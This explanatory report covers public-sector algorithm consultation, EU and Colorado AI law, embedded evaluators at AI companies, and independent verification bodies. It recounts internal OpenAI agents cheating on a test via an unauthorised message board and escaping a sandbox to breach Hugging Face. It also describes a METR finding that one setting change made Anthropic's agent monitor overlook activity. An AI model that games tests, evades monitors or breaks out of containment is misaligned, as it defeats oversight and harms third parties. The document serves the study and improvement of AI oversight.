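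This evidence is limited because all eight Allegheny documents come from the county or from people it commissioned, and an official document can leave out parents who did attend. The analysis also quotes the later documents rather than the tender, so its claim that procurement settled the important choices rests mostly on the order of events. Its claims about what the documents record are better supported. A family that reads the county's list of questions learns how many meetings took place, but not whether anyone objected to scoring poverty or how the county replied.

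### Amsterdam: a council that said no

Amsterdam had reason to be careful because an algorithm for the national childcare-benefits system had contributed to wrongful fraud accusations against nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021. More than half of the city's own investigations into new applications found no wrongdoing, and the city hoped Smart Check would reduce the number of such investigations. It projected that the system would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

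Smart Check's design followed most of the available advice on responsible AI. It used 15 characteristics, such as a person's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender and nationality. Staff could see how each characteristic contributed to a score. The city's data protection officer, an independent data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved it.

City staff presented the plan to the Participation Council in autumn 2021, two years into development. "We wanted to know, is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" van der Vliet recalled. Two more meetings did not persuade the members, and in March 2022 they advised the city to stop. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, they objected that variables such as year of birth were discriminatory and that the city was using residents' personal data without enough transparency or democratic control. They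 also thought the intrusion was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The developers removed age and some other variables and continued the project.

The first bias test came that May. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives results for the original model on several definitions of fairness:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
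|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flags | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of the group that it flags wrongly | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share flagged among those who need no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model treats non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse on the last. The city chose to equalise the second, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That choice has an arithmetical cost:

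share wrongly flagged = share flagged × share of flags that are wrong

For non-Dutch applicants, the share wrongly flagged is 53.04% × 33.33%, or 17.68%. If the model flags one group more often than another, it can wrongly flag the same share of both only if a larger share of its flags are wrong for the group it flags less often. A city cannot calculate whether it is worse to wrongly flag a larger share of one group or to have less reliable flags for the other. Lenhart's memo says that the people directly affected should help choose, and applicants who had been investigated would have had views on the question. Neither account of the project mentions anyone asking the council to make this choice.

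The developers then reweighted the training data until the model wrongly flagged similar shares of Western and non-Western applicants. This made things worse for full-time parents, whom the model was already more likely to wrongly flag. In a live pilot of nearly 1,600 applications that ended in August 2023, the bias reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

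The sources disagree about whether the model otherwise worked. Lighthouse Reports found that it led to more investigations and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. The city's platform reports that it "appeared to perform better than the old method" and produced fewer false positives. The journalists, who based their figures on totals from the city, give a plausible explanation for the extra flags. More than half the training cases had merited investigation, but caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of applicants, so the model's threshold was probably too low. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags but not necessarily removed the bias. Lighthouse Reports also writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, while the Pulitzer Center's article says a human reviewed the same applications. A clean comparison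 would have required such parallel reviews.

Everyone agrees that the city could not rule out discrimination. Early in November 2023, Hans de Zwart, an outside adviser, recommended ending the project, and later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped it. The project manager had wanted another twelve months. The elected city council, which had first heard of the pilot in the month it was due to start, endorsed the decision the following April. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000 plus €35,000 for Deloitte, but said the total was only an estimate because its own staff had done much of the work.

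Caseworkers went back to screening applications, even though the city's analysis had found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. As of June 2025, the city had repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias. Van der Vliet told the journalists that her council had always been critical of the old method too.

The platform concludes that citizens played "a crucial role". They did change the variables, and the alderman's reason for stopping Smart Check matched one of their objections. But he acted on the bias results, twenty months after the citizens had told the city to stop. If the pilot had shown no bias, Smart Check would probably have continued, although the council's objection about proportionality would still have applied.

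### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, this duty applies to public bodies and to private companies that provide public services, for most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk. It also covers certain uses in banking and insurance. Other private deployers, including most employers, have no such duty under this article.

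An assessment covers six things: the process in which the deployer will use the system, how long and how often it will use it, which groups are likely to be affected, the specific risks to them, the arrangements for human oversight, and what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including how it will handle complaints. The deployer sends the results to a regulator. It may rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case, or on one by the system's provider, and must update anything that goes out of date.

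Consultation is not compulsory, because it appears only in a recital, an explanatory passage that creates no duty of its own. The European Commission's *Recital 96* says that deployers "could involve" representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations "where appropriate". Article 27 itself does not require the deployer to publish the assessment or send it to the people it concerns. *Assessing Fundamental Rights Risks in High-Risk AI Systems* (Riehle, 2026) reports that public benefits are among the critical fields the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency examined in its study of high-risk AI, so a tool like Smart Check would probably need an assessment. Amsterdam would have had to write down who might suffer and how, but could have done so without meeting the Participation Council.

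As of December 2026 even this duty does not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses. Systems already on the market by then fall under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A bank could therefore keep using an older credit-scoring system without an assessment as long as nobody significantly redesigns it. The amendment also lets deployers reuse parts of their existing data protection assessments. This saves work, but an assessment centred on personal data can easily miss a harm such as an unannounced home visit.

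Public authorities that are willing to do more than the minimum can use *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, written by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Danish Institute for Human Rights. The guide takes them through five phases.

In the United States, Colorado has retreated further. Its 2024 AI Act would have required deployers of high-risk systems to manage risks and assess impacts, but the state never implemented it (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). On 14 May 2026 the governor signed Senate Bill 26-189, which repeals and replaces the Act. The new law concentrates on notice, record-keeping and human review, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*, and it drops the requirement for impact assessments, according to Tech Jack Solutions (2026). People will therefore learn more about decisions after they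 are made, but the law will do less to make deployers consider the people affected beforehand.

The replacement covers decisions made from 1 January 2027. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned in May that a lawsuit by the AI developer xAI could delay it, though on 20 November Zweifel-Keegan still gave the January date. The detailed rules were unfinished in late October. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The attorney general's office had offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations".

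### Delay and false legitimacy

Consultation takes time, and delaying a useful system can hurt people too. If Allegheny's tool identifies children in danger more accurately than staff can alone, as its ethical reviewers assumed, then each month of delay leaves some children in danger whom the tool would have helped staff identify. Amsterdam's projections imply that a year's delay to a working Smart Check would have cost €2.4 million.

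However, consultation did not cause much delay in either case. Amsterdam's council held three meetings over about six months, and the developers kept working throughout. The pilot began a year after the council's advice because the city was trying to make the model fair. Allegheny had about two years between its tender and its launch, enough time to meet parents without postponing anything. If Amsterdam had followed the advice in March 2022, it would have saved whatever it spent afterwards. But it might never have learned that its caseworkers were biased, although it could have tested their decisions without building an algorithm to replace them.

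The objection that consultation causes delay is stronger when it applies to every minor tool, or when any one group has an indefinite veto. Setting a deadline for advice and scaling the effort to the risk partly address this objection.

The opposite worry is that consultation changes nothing and only makes the deployer look legitimate. Allegheny's list of questions is good evidence for this, since it presents the number of meetings as proof of engagement. Amsterdam is a mixed case. The city overrode the council's main advice, and its platform later described the project as a success for participation. But the council members had refused in writing and then withdrawn, so nobody could honestly claim they had consented, and journalists could later compare their warning with the results.

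*Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* argues that consultation restrains an agency only when an outside authority supports it, and that a well-designed process that restrained an agency without legal backing would be a counterexample. Amsterdam is not one, because the council's "no" did not stop the pilot. Oakland's commission is backed by an ordinance, but its nine volunteers have no full-time staff and have struggled to get information from the police. When the commission did not receive documents it had requested, the group Secure Justice went to court in 2021, arguing that the city had broken its own ordinance.

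## Getting outside examiners inside the company

Oakland's privacy commissioners could advise the city council against a police tool, but they struggled to get documents about it. Outside examiners of a large AI developer's systems have the same trouble, usually with less legal backing. They have to negotiate an access agreement, a contract that sets out what they may examine, for how long, and what they may publish, and they cannot vouch for anything it excludes.

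In a third-party audit, someone who neither built nor runs a system or company examines it against stated criteria. Most outside examiners test leading models remotely, sending questions through an interface the developer provides and studying the answers. This shows fairly well what the model does when asked, but not whether the developer's staff would notice if it misbehaved while working for them. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) therefore argue for embedded evaluators, outside examiners who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's.

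### The choices in an access agreement

The parties have to agree on which systems the examiner may test, and at what stage of a model's life. Tests of a finished model support conclusions about little beyond that model. Charnock and colleagues mention that the rate at which OpenAI's o3 model talked about being tested rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of its training. An examiner can detect a trend like this only with access to checkpoints, the versions of a model that a developer saves during training.

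The developer's own safeguards need a separate examination. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, sent one staff member to Anthropic for three weeks to attack part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own). The evaluator found that changing one setting mislabelled an agent's activity, which made the monitor much less likely to check it. Questioning the finished model would not have exposed this flaw, which METR called "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure.

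With black-box access, an examiner sees only a model's inputs and outputs. White-box access adds its internal workings, such as the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the hidden layers (the intermediate calculations between question and answer). Grey-box access is in between, and may include the probabilities the model gave to possible answers. A black-box examiner can show that a model is able to give a bad answer by finding one, but finding none shows less, because the model may detect that it is being tested and the developer controls what the interface returns. White-box access lets the examiner check whether an answer fits the calculation that supposedly produced it.

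Examiners can use documents and interviews to draw conclusions about the company rather than the model. The records behind a safety claim may show that staff tested their monitor only against weak attacks. Engineers can explain habits that nobody wrote down, and their accounts may contradict the official ones. But engineers may also censor themselves, or move a sensitive discussion to a channel the examiner cannot see.

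Developers constantly change their monitoring and their agents' permissions, so a three-week review in March is good evidence about that month but weaker evidence about later ones. A developer that picks the dates may also choose a time when it expects a good result. Regulators in other industries deal with these problems by inspecting unannounced, as they do at food and drug factories, or by stationing inspectors on site. The US nuclear regulator keeps at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant. Examiners who stay for years can check whether a repair lasts, but they may grow too friendly with the people they examine.

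An examiner's computing budget limits how many tests they can run, and therefore how rare a fault they can rule out. If they run n independent tests, all typical of real use, and see no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, because (1 − 3/n)ⁿ is close to 0.05. After 300 clean tests, the examiner can rule out a failure rate above 1%. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean tests.

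Whoever controls publication determines what everyone else can conclude from a review. Charnock and colleagues distinguish four levels of disclosure: silence, a bare statement that a review took place, a summary, and a detailed report. The bare statement may be worse than silence if people take it to mean that the review found no problems. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every quarter. The developer would have a narrow right to redact, and the evaluator would say whether the redactions affected the conclusions.

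They also recommend continuous assessment and judge that the benefits substantially outweigh the risks. That may well be right, but the evidence consists mainly of two short pilots and comparisons with other industries, and they do not estimate what it would cost a developer to host evaluators permanently.

### What more access buys

Auditors ask for more access and companies resist, usually without any measurements of how much it would help. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, supplied some in November. They simulated auditors by training small neural networks, which they call probes, to carry out three audit tasks. Then they varied the following resources:

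- access, from the model's output alone to its hidden layers
- data, the number of queries or transcripts the auditor could use
- compute, the size of the probe.

They ran every combination 64 times. If P(a, d, c) is the best audit quality that a probe achieves with access a, data d and compute c, then data can replace access wherever

P(less access, more data, c) = P(more access, less data, c)

On a chart of two resources, the combinations that give equal quality form a curve, like a contour line on a map. Where the curve slopes, it shows how much of one resource can replace some of the other. Where it runs parallel to one resource's axis, adding more of that resource doesn't change the quality.

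**Measuring unequal treatment.** The auditor had to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a lending model approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other, the gap is 0.15. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers (programs that sort cases into two classes) on synthetic data and gave them a wide range of gaps. The auditor could use between 4 and 100 queries.

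Except with small probes, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Bigger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, but access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the model's outputs define the gap, and the difficulty is estimating two averages from a small sample. The uncertainty of an average shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so 100 queries give roughly five times the precision of four queries.

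To test whether an auditor could catch a cheating developer, Goyal and colleagues had a simulated developer sometimes answer a query with the model's response to a different input, chosen to flip the verdict while looking plausible. A bank would be doing the same if, asked how its model treated one applicant, it sent back the decision on another. The researchers trained 1,500 classifiers for this task and scored the auditor by the chance that it would rank a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

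An auditor who saw only the model's verdicts scored about 0.5, regardless of how many queries it made or how large its probe was. Access to the model's raw score raised the auditor's score by 0.08 on average. Adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input by 0.05. With full access, the auditor scored about 0.69, averaged over all data and compute budgets, so many manipulations still went undetected. More data helped only when the auditor could see more than the verdicts, and only up to about 100 queries per model.

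**Detecting lies.** The last task used four real language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, made by Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to something it otherwise got right. The scores, on the same scale, show a partial trade between access and data:

| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
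| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Giving an auditor without hidden layers thirty times as many transcripts can make up most of the shortfall, but on average it still does slightly worse than an auditor with one hidden layer and 100 transcripts. Each layer after the first added 0.01 or less. Using a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

Results varied widely between models. Probes that used only the reply text scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral's model. For Mistral's model, extra data could in fact replace access to the hidden layers. All the probes did much worse on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. Even with full access and the largest set of transcripts, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind, in which a model picks a different answer because the situation involves possible harm, scores on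 two of the models were no better than chance. More data often lowered scores on unfamiliar kinds of lies, and so did more access in some cases, probably because the probes had learned the quirks of the lies they were trained on.

An auditor who wants to know whether a hiring tool favours men can give up access to the tool's internals in exchange for enough queries. This is useful for a union or a civil rights group, because companies guard their internals most closely. But an auditor who suspects the company of doctoring the tool's answers should not accept that trade, since a larger number of doctored answers is no easier to check.

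The exact exchange rates will not carry over to real audits. Goyal and colleagues knew the right answers in advance and could train probes on more than a thousand models, whereas a real auditor has one model and no answer key. The classifiers in the first two tasks took only five numbers as input. "Compute" meant the size of the probe, which has little to do with the cost of running a large model thousands of times. The charts show the best of the 64 runs on the test data, which overstates how well an auditor would do. However, a cleverer method might achieve more with the same resources. The experiment left out documents, interviews and time, although Goyal and colleagues suggest adding some of them to later versions.

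### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, internal OpenAI models escaped an isolated testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Goyal and colleagues, California's Senate Bill 53 did not require OpenAI to report this, because the law's narrow definition of a critical safety incident leaves out behaviour during evaluations. OpenAI still agreed to an outside inquiry, the only one that took place.

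Two METR staff members and a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, carried out the investigation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on 26 August 2026, names them as Ryan Greenblatt, Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days instead of the planned two, because OpenAI agreed to further visits so that they could clear up questions and fix weaknesses in earlier drafts.

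The agreement restricted the investigators to seven questions settled beforehand. OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work, including their raw reasoning, and arranged conversations with staff. The investigators could not query the main model involved or look directly at the infrastructure data. They also had about 1.2 million message-board entries, too many for three people to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable and cost roughly $400,000 in usage fees. The investigators took no payment, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report.

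The outside examiners still learned a good deal. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on a test, and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The most common motive in the agents' written reasoning was to find out how the test's scoring worked, and they seldom seemed to want to deceive people. Black-box questions put to a released model would not have uncovered these facts about why the models behaved as they did.

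However, the investigators could not replay events with the model under different conditions, which is the obvious way to test an explanation drawn from transcripts. The agreement also excluded three important subjects that Hugging Face would presumably want to know about: how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended, and whether the company's own investigation and repairs were adequate.

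The dates also limited the investigation. OpenAI defined the incident as lasting from 7 to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from that week. But the company said in its own presentation that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and that the compromise of its infrastructure continued after 13 July. OpenAI also published a separate report, which the investigators had not seen in advance and did not check. Greenblatt acknowledges these limits and still calls OpenAI's cooperation an excellent precedent. It is an excellent precedent for access to transcripts but a weaker one for accountability, because the company under investigation chose the period, agreed the questions and could cut the report.

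### Pledges in September, contracts in November

In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies promised to go much further. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to hosting an outside team with "ongoing access", desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of its internal risk assessors. Charnock and colleagues write that the pledge let Anthropic redact material that was security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but did not let it remove a finding because it was unflattering. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) dates a similar pledge by OpenAI's Sam Altman to 12 September.

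Outside researchers quickly set out what they would count as keeping these promises. On 18 September more than a hundred of them, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, published the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want companies to use several independent organisations, protect them from retaliation, and give them the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff. They also want evaluators to have full editorial control and unfiltered contact with company boards. Daniel Ho, one of the signatories, later found in an experiment with Goyal and Cen that such deep access adds little when the task is to measure a fairness gap. But the conditions also cover incidents and working practices, which evaluators cannot learn about from a model's hidden layers.

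In late September 2026, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* warned that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings carried little weight in decisions. Apollo, which tests models for covert attempts to undermine their developers, proposed that evaluators try to confirm or refute a company's specific safety claims. Examiners with a specific claim to test know what evidence to demand, whereas a general right to look around depends on their knowing where to look.

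By then, OpenAI had published its own principles for outside assessors. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), these include time to fix problems before findings are published. Such a delay is reasonable for a security hole that attackers could use, but less so for evidence that a public assurance was false.

Publication soon became the main dispute. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), published on 13 October, cites two unnamed people familiar with the talks, who said Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Amodei had said the month before that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". The companies feared exposing trade secrets. Another source told Reuters that the information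 an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk can be what labs consider crucial intellectual property. If so, companies and evaluators will argue about redactions even when both act in good faith.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, the interpretability company Goodfire and the nonprofit research lab Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says they will evaluate the alignment of its models, its safeguards and its monitoring. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms of one agreement in unusual detail, so it is possible to compare them with what came before:

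| | September pledges | Evaluators' minimum conditions | Transluce's agreement with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Like an employee's (both chief executives) | Equal to that of senior staff doing comparable work | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with selected evaluations, transcripts and safety documents |
| Further requests | Not specified | Company facilitates access, with exceptions for customers' data | OpenAI decides, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused |
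| Length | Ongoing (Amodei, for Anthropic) | Not specified | Six weeks from early December, with a fuller assessment intended in early 2027 |
| Choice of people | Not specified | Independent organisations with disclosed conflicts | OpenAI must approve each person |
| Editorial control | Evaluators keep it | Evaluators keep it | Transluce keeps it |
| Redaction | Listed kinds of sensitive material (Amodei, for Anthropic) | Time-limited, to protect critical interests | OpenAI may request cuts of any non-public information |
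| Internal-only models | No stated exclusion | No stated exclusion | Transluce may not publish results |
| Contact with the board | Not specified | Prompt and unfiltered | A board safety committee gets the full report, and Transluce can approach it directly |
| Payment | Not specified | None that depends on findings | None, though OpenAI covers the computing costs |

OpenAI did well on contact with the board and on payment but fell short on access. Transluce says the arrangement is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) likewise found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman had promised.

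The redaction clause is broader than it looks, because nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns that an outsider does not is non-public. OpenAI may use the clause sparingly, and it has a reason to, since Transluce can say publicly if redactions affect its conclusions, but readers would then know only that something important was missing.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models could matter more. The main model in the Hugging Face incident was internal, and Greenblatt estimates that the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for about 5% of the activity. Under the Transluce terms, evaluators who had found the danger beforehand could have told the board's committee but not the public or Hugging Face.

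Apollo Research has a longer agreement, with OpenAI. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six from Apollo working at the company for four months, with "scoped rules of access", to find out whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' controls. OpenAI agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, and Apollo seems to have used this right already. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might leave the team unable to settle some of its main questions. It is too early to tell how much the limits will affect the findings, but at least the public has heard about them at the start.

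Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with voluntarily choosing credible partners but argues that it has still failed to meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI says the programme meets a different set of commitments, the White House Accord, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible. A company can therefore keep one promise while quietly dropping a stronger one. Outsiders who relied on the stronger promise can do nothing about it, because a chief executive's public statement gives them no right of access to the company.

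Anthropic's arrangements are harder to compare with its pledge. In September, the company announced a partnership on embedded evaluation with Accenture, a consulting firm. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), summarising the Reuters investigation, says that Anthropic acknowledged approving new evaluators' reports. This is compatible with Amodei's promise if approval means a check for secrets, but not if it means a right to refuse publication.

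By the four-part test, embedded evaluation mainly provides independent judgement. Affected people receive whatever information remains after redaction. They have no voice in the evaluation, since neither the minimum conditions nor the Transluce terms give them a way to suggest what evaluators should examine. The November pilots concentrate on deception, manipulation and loss of control. Those are serious risks for everybody, but an evaluator looking for them would be unlikely to check whether a system misidentifies women in Tennessee.

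### Secrets, security and privacy

The companies have reasons for caution. An evaluator who spends months inside a developer will overhear conversations and learn methods that aren't written down, and may later work for a rival. Internal messaging channels mix safety discussions with business strategy and personal information, and logs of a model's use may contain customers' data. Records can also become evidence in court. Charnock and colleagues cite a case in which a US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A company that volunteers for scrutiny may therefore take legal risks that a more secretive competitor avoids.

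Letting examiners inside is in some ways more secure than having them test remotely. Remote testers need credentials that work over the internet and can be stolen. An examiner using a company laptop in a locked room exposes less. The European Central Bank's inspectors already work this way, with secured offices at the bank they are inspecting and read-only access to its systems. In American patent disputes, experts read the other side's source code on a guarded computer and may not take a copy away. Requiring evaluators to wait before joining a competitor would reduce the remaining risk to trade secrets.

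Some protections hinder the examination. According to Reuters, the measures under discussion included having lab employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. An engineer is unlikely to criticise a manager's decision while a colleague is in the room, which is why the AI Evaluator Forum asks for candid one-to-one conversations. The bar on working at two labs is easier to defend, but few people are qualified for this work, and the bar would also prevent an evaluator from comparing two companies' current safeguards.

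Tiered reports can meet many objections to publication. The public gets the findings, methods and limits, while a body bound to confidentiality gets the full text. The Transluce agreement has two tiers. Its weakness is that the full report goes to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is independent of management but still part of the organisation under examination. Charnock and colleagues would eventually add a government tier for serious problems that the company has failed to resolve. That would put the evidence before someone with power over the company, though affected people would still not see it.

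Under the Transluce terms, a dispute about a redaction goes to a contact at OpenAI, then to its executives and the same board committee. A neutral arbitrator would be better. The arbitrator could read the disputed passage in confidence and decide, within a fixed number of days, whether publishing it would reveal a real secret or merely embarrass the company. Without a deadline, the company could win many disputes by waiting until the finding was out of date. But arbitration would not help with subjects the contract had excluded from the start, such as the state of OpenAI's safeguards in the August inquiry.

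### When a deployer holds the records

Examiners can have just as much trouble getting information from a deployer, even when they have legal authority to examine it. From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to accuse claimants of fraud, often without human review. The agency later rechecked more than 22,000 accusations the system had made on its own and found that 93% were wrong. The state's auditor general, whose job is to examine state agencies, needs no invitation or contract to do so, but still could not get adequate data on MiDAS.

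A right to demand records is of little use if the agency never kept them in a usable form or its software cannot produce them. The time to prevent this is before the purchase, when a deployer can require its supplier to log each automated decision with the information behind it and the software version that made it, and to let an auditor extract a random sample.

Checking a random sample of case files requires much less access than placing an examiner inside OpenAI. An auditor can use the sample to estimate how often a system wrongly accuses people, without seeing its source code or hidden layers. If 93 out of 100 randomly chosen files had contained mistaken accusations, Michigan's auditor could have said with 95% confidence that the error rate was between about 86% and 97%.

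## Licensing and paying examiners so that they stay independent

Michigan's auditor general could not get adequate data on MiDAS, but the unemployment agency had not chosen its auditor and could not hire a friendlier one the next year. Most outside examiners of AI systems lack that protection, because the company they examine has invited or hired them and can choose not to do so again.

An independent verification organisation (IVO) is an examiner licensed or designated by an outside body to check whether an AI system meets set requirements. The licence is meant to make the examiner answer to someone other than the client. Four American states passed laws on independent verification in 2026, but no licensed IVO is operating under them yet. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) describe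 in detail how an IVO might operate.

### From licence to loss of licence

Suppose a hospital wants to use a company's software to rank applicants for nursing jobs. In the design by Kalkar and colleagues, a designation body, which may be a government agency or a standalone institution, decides which organisations are competent and independent enough to examine such software. Individual examiners could prove their skills in proficiency tests like those that forensic laboratories use. Lawmakers, not the examining organisations, decide which uses need verification. They would consider how severe and reversible the harm could be, how vulnerable the affected people are, and whether existing oversight is already adequate. Ranking applicants would probably need verification, but using the same model to draft emails would not.

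The IVO then defines the scope of its review. It records the software version, the permitted and excluded uses, the people affected, who makes the final hiring decision, and anything left out of the review. Its finding applies only within that scope, so a seller can't present one good result as approval of the whole brand. If the company updates the model, or the hospital starts using it to rank surgeons, somebody has to reassess it.

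Before testing starts, the IVO writes down its question, its methods and the evidence it needs, which makes it harder to change the question after seeing the results. The developer has some of this evidence, such as training data and error rates, and the hospital has the rest, including complaints, logs and information about how recruiters act on the rankings. A company that objects to a request has to propose an alternative, and a neutral arbitrator makes a binding decision. If evidence is still missing, the IVO can issue a finding of insufficient evidence, so a company can't pass by withholding records.

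The company and the designation body receive the full report. The hospital learns how the software performs in its own hiring but does not receive the developer's trade secrets. Job applicants get a public statement giving the boundary, the result and the limitations.

The company may correct a fault and ask for a retest, which also covers anything the correction might have broken. If the company disputes the finding, another IVO that had no part in the original work reviews the finding, and a common fund pays for the review. Unresolved disagreements stay in the record.

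An IVO can also lose its licence. California's new law requires the state to write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. These procedures must take account of problems such as conflicts of interest, misrepresentation and lapses in cybersecurity. Connecticut's law goes further by letting the state revoke its approval if a verified model causes the kind of harm the IVO checked for and that harm reveals a serious weakness in the IVO's methods. This gives examiners a reason not to be lenient, but it works best for harms that people notice. If a ranking tool quietly passes over older nurses, for example, there is no accident to trace back to the examiner.

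Renewal gets less attention. An early version of California's bill would have ended each designation after three years unless the state renewed it, according to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The final law requires a yearly report from each IVO and sets no term.

### Who pays

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, grade an auditor's independence from 0 to 3 according to who controls the auditor. A company that reviews itself gets 0, and a second team in the same reporting line gets 1. A separate organisation that the company pays gets 2, the grade they give most third-party audits of algorithms. An auditor gets 3 only if someone other than the company appoints and pays it, and it has enforceable rights of access.

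California and Illinois both let the examined company pay, and both forbid it to make the fee depend on the result. That prevents a bonus for a good report. It does not prevent the company from choosing another examiner next year. If a harsh finding raises the chance of losing a client by q, and the client is worth V in future fees, then the expected cost of honesty is

q × V

An examiner who thinks that a harsh report adds a 50% chance of losing $4 million in future work is giving up $2 million by writing it. (Both figures are invented.)

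The best evidence that it matters how examiners are chosen and paid comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid their own environmental auditors. For a random group of plants, the researchers and the regulator assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. Auditors under the old system tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The assigned auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited then polluted less. The experiment changed assignment, payment and checking together, so it cannot show how much payment alone contributed. It is also easier to recheck a chimney's emissions than to recheck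 whether an AI developer's safeguards are adequate.

A company can pay for an examination without choosing the examiner. Kalkar and colleagues point to Britain's financial regulator, which can order an independent expert review of a firm at the firm's expense. This removes much of the pressure on the examiner, provided the regulator makes the choice itself rather than just approving the firm's candidate.

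An examiner paid by the state has no client to please but depends on a legislature for funding. Connecticut will run its verification pilot "within available appropriations", and a government that buys AI or wants to attract AI companies may be reluctant to fund unfavorable findings about them. State salaries may also be too low to attract people whom developers want to hire.

Philanthropic donors can quickly fund work that neither companies nor governments want done. But they also choose which questions get money, can withdraw it without explanation, and may have investments in the industry.

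A levy on the industry separates the money from the choice of examiner. In the following example all the numbers are invented. Four developers pay 0.02% of their revenue into a fund:

| Invented company | Yearly revenue | Levy |
|---|---|---|
| A | $60 billion | $12 million |
| B | $30 billion | $6 million |
| C | $8 billion | $1.6 million |
| D | $2 billion | $0.4 million |
| Total | $100 billion | $20 million |

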